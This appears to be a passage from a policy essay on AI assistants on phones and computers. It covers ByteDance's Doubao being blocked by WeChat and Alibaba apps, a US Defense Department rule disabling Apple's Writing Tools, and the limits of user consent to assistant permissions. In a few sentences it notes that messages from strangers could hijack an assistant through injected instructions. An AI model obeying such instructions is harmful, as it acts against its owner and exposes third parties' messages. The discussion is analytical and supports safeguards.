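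The Doubao phone shows how a dispute can go when an app refuses access and no such setting exists. In December 2025, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, launched a preview of its Doubao assistant in China on the Nubia M153, a phone made by ZTE. The assistant could read the screen and had system-level permission to simulate taps, so it could operate other companies' apps without their cooperation.

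Within days, some owners reported that WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, had logged them out or blocked their logins. ByteDance switched off Doubao's ability to operate WeChat. WeChat said it had taken no special action and that the phone had probably triggered existing security checks. Alibaba's shopping and payment apps also restricted the assistant. On 5 December ByteDance announced its own limits on Doubao's use in banking and payment apps, some games, and schemes that reward users for activity. It asked for clearer industry-wide rules and objected to blanket refusals that would deny people reasonable uses of AI.

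Security and business motives could each explain the apps' behaviour. Fraudsters also automate accounts, and a payment company can't easily tell a helpful agent from a hijacked one. But an assistant that compares prices also bypasses a shop's advertisements and recommendations. The phone's maker, the assistant's developer and the owner had all agreed to the access, but the app companies could still stop it because they control the accounts on their own servers.

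This is a reason to give apps a formal right to refuse assistants, because a visible setting would do less harm than locking owners out of their accounts. It is also a reason to limit that right. An app that blocked every assistant from its payment screen could plausibly cite security, but regulators should be suspicious if it admitted Gemini and refused an equally secure rival.

### The employer

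Organisations already make this decision for their staff. The US Defense Department's security guide for macOS 26, dated 11 February 2026, requires administrators to disable Writing Tools, Apple's feature for rewriting and summarising text. STIG Viewer's *The macOS system must disable Apple Intelligence Writing Tools* (2026), a republished copy of the requirement, explains that using off-device AI "poses a data loss risk", meaning that sensitive information could leave the organisation's control. Someone who asks the tool to polish a draft may send its contents to a server without thinking of this as sharing a document.

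The rule makes no exception for Private Cloud Compute, although Apple says its servers keep nothing. Attestation can show which software received a draft, but the draft has still left the department's computers. That is a sensible reason to refuse for an organisation that has to account for where its information goes. The rule also blocks any help the feature could have given without sending anything off the Mac.

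The stated reason is unrelated to injected instructions. An employer could satisfy it by allowing only on-device AI and still have an assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email. The guide covers macOS 26, which came before Siri AI, so organisations moving to macOS 27 will need to decide separately whether an assistant may send messages or use other apps.

Employers have the staff to compare products and a legitimate interest in their own documents, but they have less authority over an employee's private chats on the same Mac. macOS 27 partly reflects this difference by letting employees turn off the accessibility access their employer gave to its security software. An employer can still forbid a feature such as Writing Tools through the Mac's configuration, but it has no control over a client's phone, where another assistant may be reading the same correspondence.

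### What users can judge

The Commission relies heavily on users to choose which assistants to use, including ones with better privacy and security, and which features each may access. That works when users can see the consequences of their choices. They can tell whether an assistant's replies sound right, whether having messages read aloud in the car is worth the loss of privacy, and whether a draft should go to a particular person.

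A permission prompt does not help much with the other choices. Even a Meta employee was surprised that Muse could read Signal. Users can see from the prompt what kind of data is involved, but not how long the developer will keep it or how often a stranger's message could hijack the assistant. Even experts would struggle to estimate how often this could happen for most phone assistants, because the companies have not published the figures. Apple's test version of macOS 27.3 shows how many messages an app could reach, which gives users a better idea of how much data is at risk, but not of how well the assistant resists attack.

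Users therefore need someone else to set a minimum standard before they choose. An independent tester could set it better than a competitor, if the system maker enforced the result and a regulator heard appeals. Users could then pick any assistant that passed, exclude particular apps from it and change their minds later. An assistant that failed should not get the same access by showing a longer warning, at least if that access would let it both read strangers' messages and act on them.

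Consent also covers only the person who gives it. The owner of the example phone can accept the risk to their own calendar, but the friends who message them have not accepted any risk. This is the best argument for keeping assistants out of private messages by default. The bank has no say over the phone's assistant either, but it can stop sending login codes through WhatsApp and ask customers to approve each login in its own app, on a screen that assistants cannot capture.
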